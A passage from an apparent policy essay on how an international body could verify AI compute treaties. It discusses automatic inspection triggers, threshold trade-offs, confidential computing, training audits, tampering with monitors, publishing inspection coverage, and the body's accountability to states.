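If a mixed-nationality team includes citizens of rival states, a director who buries its finding has to expect one of them to object. Such teams would work more slowly and might leak. A state could try to weaken a team by rejecting particular inspectors, so a treaty should require it to object when it first sees the list of names, not after the team is on its way. No treaty can stop a state from threatening its own citizens, as happened to the ICC's American staff. Capping each nationality at 15% of the staff would limit how many people the body could lose to such a threat, but it would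 also exclude many Americans with the right skills.

### Automatic triggers

Nobody has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, partly because a request is an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose starting inspections automatically when measurements of compute look abnormal. Such a trigger might work as follows:

1. Each data centre declares what it is doing, and the body works out how much electricity and network traffic to expect.
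2. Software compares these figures with data from power grids, chip exports and cloud companies.
3. If the gap stays above a set threshold for several days, the software alerts the body and the host state at the same moment.
4. Inspectors leave for the site unless a large majority of the council votes to stop them.

An ally of the host would then have to vote openly against an inspection, whereas now it can protect the host just by not asking for one.

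The threshold decides a good deal. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 data centres are hiding a training run. A low threshold might catch nine of them but also go off at 2% of the innocent sites, while a high one might catch six and go off at 0.2%:

- low threshold: 9 hidden runs + about 20 false alarms = 29 inspections
- high threshold: 6 hidden runs + about 2 false alarms = 8 inspections

A state with 600 of the data centres would get about 12 of the 20 false alarms, so it would have a legitimate reason to want the high threshold. The unit also matters, since Chinese chips are weaker on average and a threshold of 10,000 chips would therefore catch smaller training runs in China than in the United States.

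A powerful state could also make the trigger useless by blocking updates to it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, while the chemical inspectors' 1997 procedures still largely work. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. A threshold of 10²⁶ would miss the new model, and the state that blocked the update could say it was being careful. To prevent this, an expert panel could revise the figure each year, and its decision would stand unless two-thirds of the council objected.

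The other weakness is that much of the data would come from the states under suspicion. Andersson Sundén and colleagues include "voluntary telemetry", or readings that operators choose to send, but an operator hiding a run would not send them. The best protection is to treat missing data as grounds for an inspection. Under a rule that allowed 48 hours for repairs, inspectors would have been sent to Russia when its radiation stations stopped transmitting in 2019, whether or not the cause was a network fault. Inspectors would waste some trips on broken equipment. A host state could still turn them away at the border, but it would have to do so publicly.

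### How ready the technology is

Triggers would need trustworthy measurements. Chip registers and tamper-evident monitors of power and network traffic could supply some. Other techniques can confirm a claim about a model without revealing the model.

Confidential computing, a feature of the newest chips, lets a tester evaluate a model without seeing its weights. The developer and the tester first read the program that will run the test. The developer then loads the model into a protected part of the chip, and the tester loads the questions. The chip releases only the final score, so the developer doesn't see the questions either.

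Another check concerns training. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, and an auditor picks some of the intervals at random and repeats the work done in them, inside the developer's own building. If the results match, the record is probably honest. Suppose the developer has falsified 5% of the intervals and the auditor repeats 50 of them:

- chance of catching at least one = 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = about 92%

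This check is efficient, but it covers only the run that the developer declared. It would not reveal a second run in another building.

| Technique | How ready it is | Who could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Companies already hold many of the records, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board thought in 2025 that an auditor could soon verify how much compute a developer has and roughly where | A state that makes its own chips or buys smuggled ones |
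| Power and traffic monitors | Engineers could add them to existing data centres, but If Anyone Builds It says current remote monitoring probably has flaws that owners could exploit | The host state |
| Confidential computing | Available in new chips, though the UN board doubts it would withstand every state | A state with skilled hackers and hands on the chip |
| Monitoring built into future chips | Experts disagree on whether it is two years away or impossible | States that make chips |
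| A data centre that rivals build and guard together | A few years with serious effort, according to the Oxford Martin School | The state where it stands, or a partner that leaves |

Some simpler methods need little new technology. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that, with the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so an operator limited to slow cables could run finished models for customers but would struggle to train new ones. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses 24 of the nuclear agency's existing tools for use on AI.

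AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments needn't wait for any of this. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could read but not change internal messages, work logs and code. The inspectors could then check compliance with rules that no meter can monitor, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. The essay accepts that this would expose trade secrets, but says that spies and departing employees already take them. Governments may find that argument more persuasive than the companies would.

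Either government could end the arrangement by expelling the inspectors. According to AI Frontiers, the other could then restrict chip supplies or sabotage suppliers and training runs. That is a real penalty, but only a great power could impose it, and an international body could hardly threaten sabotage. The threat would be a deterrent between the two rivals but would do nothing for a third country that had relied on the inspections.

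Whoever builds the monitoring equipment could hide something in it, as American technicians reportedly did in Iraq. One precaution is to order more devices than necessary and let each side take some apart. If a manufacturer had rigged 10 of 100 power meters, a government that dismantled 20 at random would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one rigged meter. It would still need engineers who could recognise the tampering, so small states would have to rely on the body or on each other. The body could certify the designs, but it would need laboratories in more than one country. Otherwise, the country hosting the laboratory would have the same opportunity to tamper as the manufacturer.

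### Several sources, and access before a dispute

More sources make the body less dependent only if different governments control them. One way to judge this is to count how many governments would have to refuse to cooperate before the body had no evidence left. For an undeclared run on Nvidia chips in the United Arab Emirates, the body might use Taiwanese factory records, American sales records and a European company's satellite images, so several governments would have to refuse. For a run on Huawei chips in China, Beijing could withhold nearly everything except the satellite images.

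Access is easier to agree on before anyone is under suspicion. States could issue visas when they join, let the body store equipment in the country, and allow inspectors to live near the largest data centres, as American inspectors once did at Votkinsk. A state could still expel them, but an expulsion is a definite event that other governments notice, whereas visa delays can keep inspectors out for months without the state announcing a refusal.

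Permanent inspectors are costly. Five at each of 120 data centres would mean 600 people, about six times the OPCW's present inspectorate, and up to $78 million a year even at treaty inspectors' pay. The IAEA carries out only roughly 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, but nuclear material can't be deleted in an instant, as computer files can. Inspectors who spend years in one place may also grow too friendly with their hosts, so the body would have to move them regularly and lose some of what they had learned.

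### Publishing what the inspectors could see

The body could also publish its coverage beside its findings. It would cost very little, and it would change how a reader saw the open and closed states in the earlier example, which had each committed ten breaches:

| | Open state | Closed state |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches found | 8 | 2 |
| Share of activity observed | 80% | 20% |
| Estimated total | 10 | 10 |
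| Totals that fit the findings | 8 to 13 | 3 to 29 |
| If inspectors had found nothing, breaches they could not rule out | Up to 1 | Up to 13 |

The last two rows exclude totals that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time, again assuming that the breaches are scattered independently.

If the report gave only the first row, the closed state would look four times better behaved. Including all the rows would show that the body knows very little about that state, so a clean report would no longer help a government much if it had kept inspectors out. The open state would also lose its reason to become less open, because if it cut coverage to 20%, its estimated total would stay at about ten and the upper limit would rise.

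The body would have to publish coverage as a range, since it can't be sure what a state has hidden. If coverage in the closed state were between 10% and 30%, the two findings would suggest a total between about 7 and 20. A state could dispute the range convincingly only by showing inspectors more. It could also try to persuade the council to keep the figures secret, so the treaty should require publication. Publishing carries some risk of showing cheats where inspectors are weak, but giving only national figures, without the names of sites, would limit that risk.

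### Power without accountability

A body with its own income, a protected director, automatic inspections and perhaps one of the keys required for large training runs would depend much less on states. Critics could reasonably ask who would control it. If faulty sensors halted a legitimate run and cost its developer $200 million, the developer's government might be unable to help.

States might also withdraw their support. In *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Marc Weller explains that the American objection to the court has a serious legal basis, the principle that no international mechanism may judge a state without its consent. The court replies that its founding states could create an institution for the common interest of all. Weller finds this "somewhat daring" but offers a stronger argument, that because any state may try foreigners for atrocities, states should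 be able to pool that power in a court.

That argument applies only partly to AI. No state has a recognised right to punish a secret training run regardless of where it happens. But states control the data centres on their own territory and the products that companies sell there, and they could pool those powers. The body could then inspect an American-owned data centre in France without American consent, but not one in Texas. Acting legally would not protect it from sanctions, as the ICC has found.

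Some proposals ask less of powerful states to keep their support. If Anyone Builds It would allow less intrusive monitoring of military and intelligence data centres, and admits that other countries may find this unfair. The exemption for soldiers that some ICC members are discussing raises the same problem, because it would apply to every country but mostly benefit those that send troops abroad. An exemption for military computing would similarly favour the United States and China, and either could move a training run into an exempt building.

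A better safeguard is to let the body act first and have its decisions reviewed afterwards. Developers and states could appeal to a tribunal that had to rule within days and could award damages. The Bustani case suggests that such a tribunal can have real authority. The OPCW argued in that case that its members' decision was political and beyond review, and it lost. Outside auditors could check the body's software and its choice of sites. Appeals would cost money and might delay urgent action, so an order to pause a training run should stay in force while the judges decide.

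The council could also keep the power to overrule the director, but only with the votes of three-quarters of all members, and with every vote published. States would then keep the final say. A powerful state could still try to gather the votes, but abstentions would count against it, and the 48 votes that removed José Bustani as head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 2002 would fall far short.
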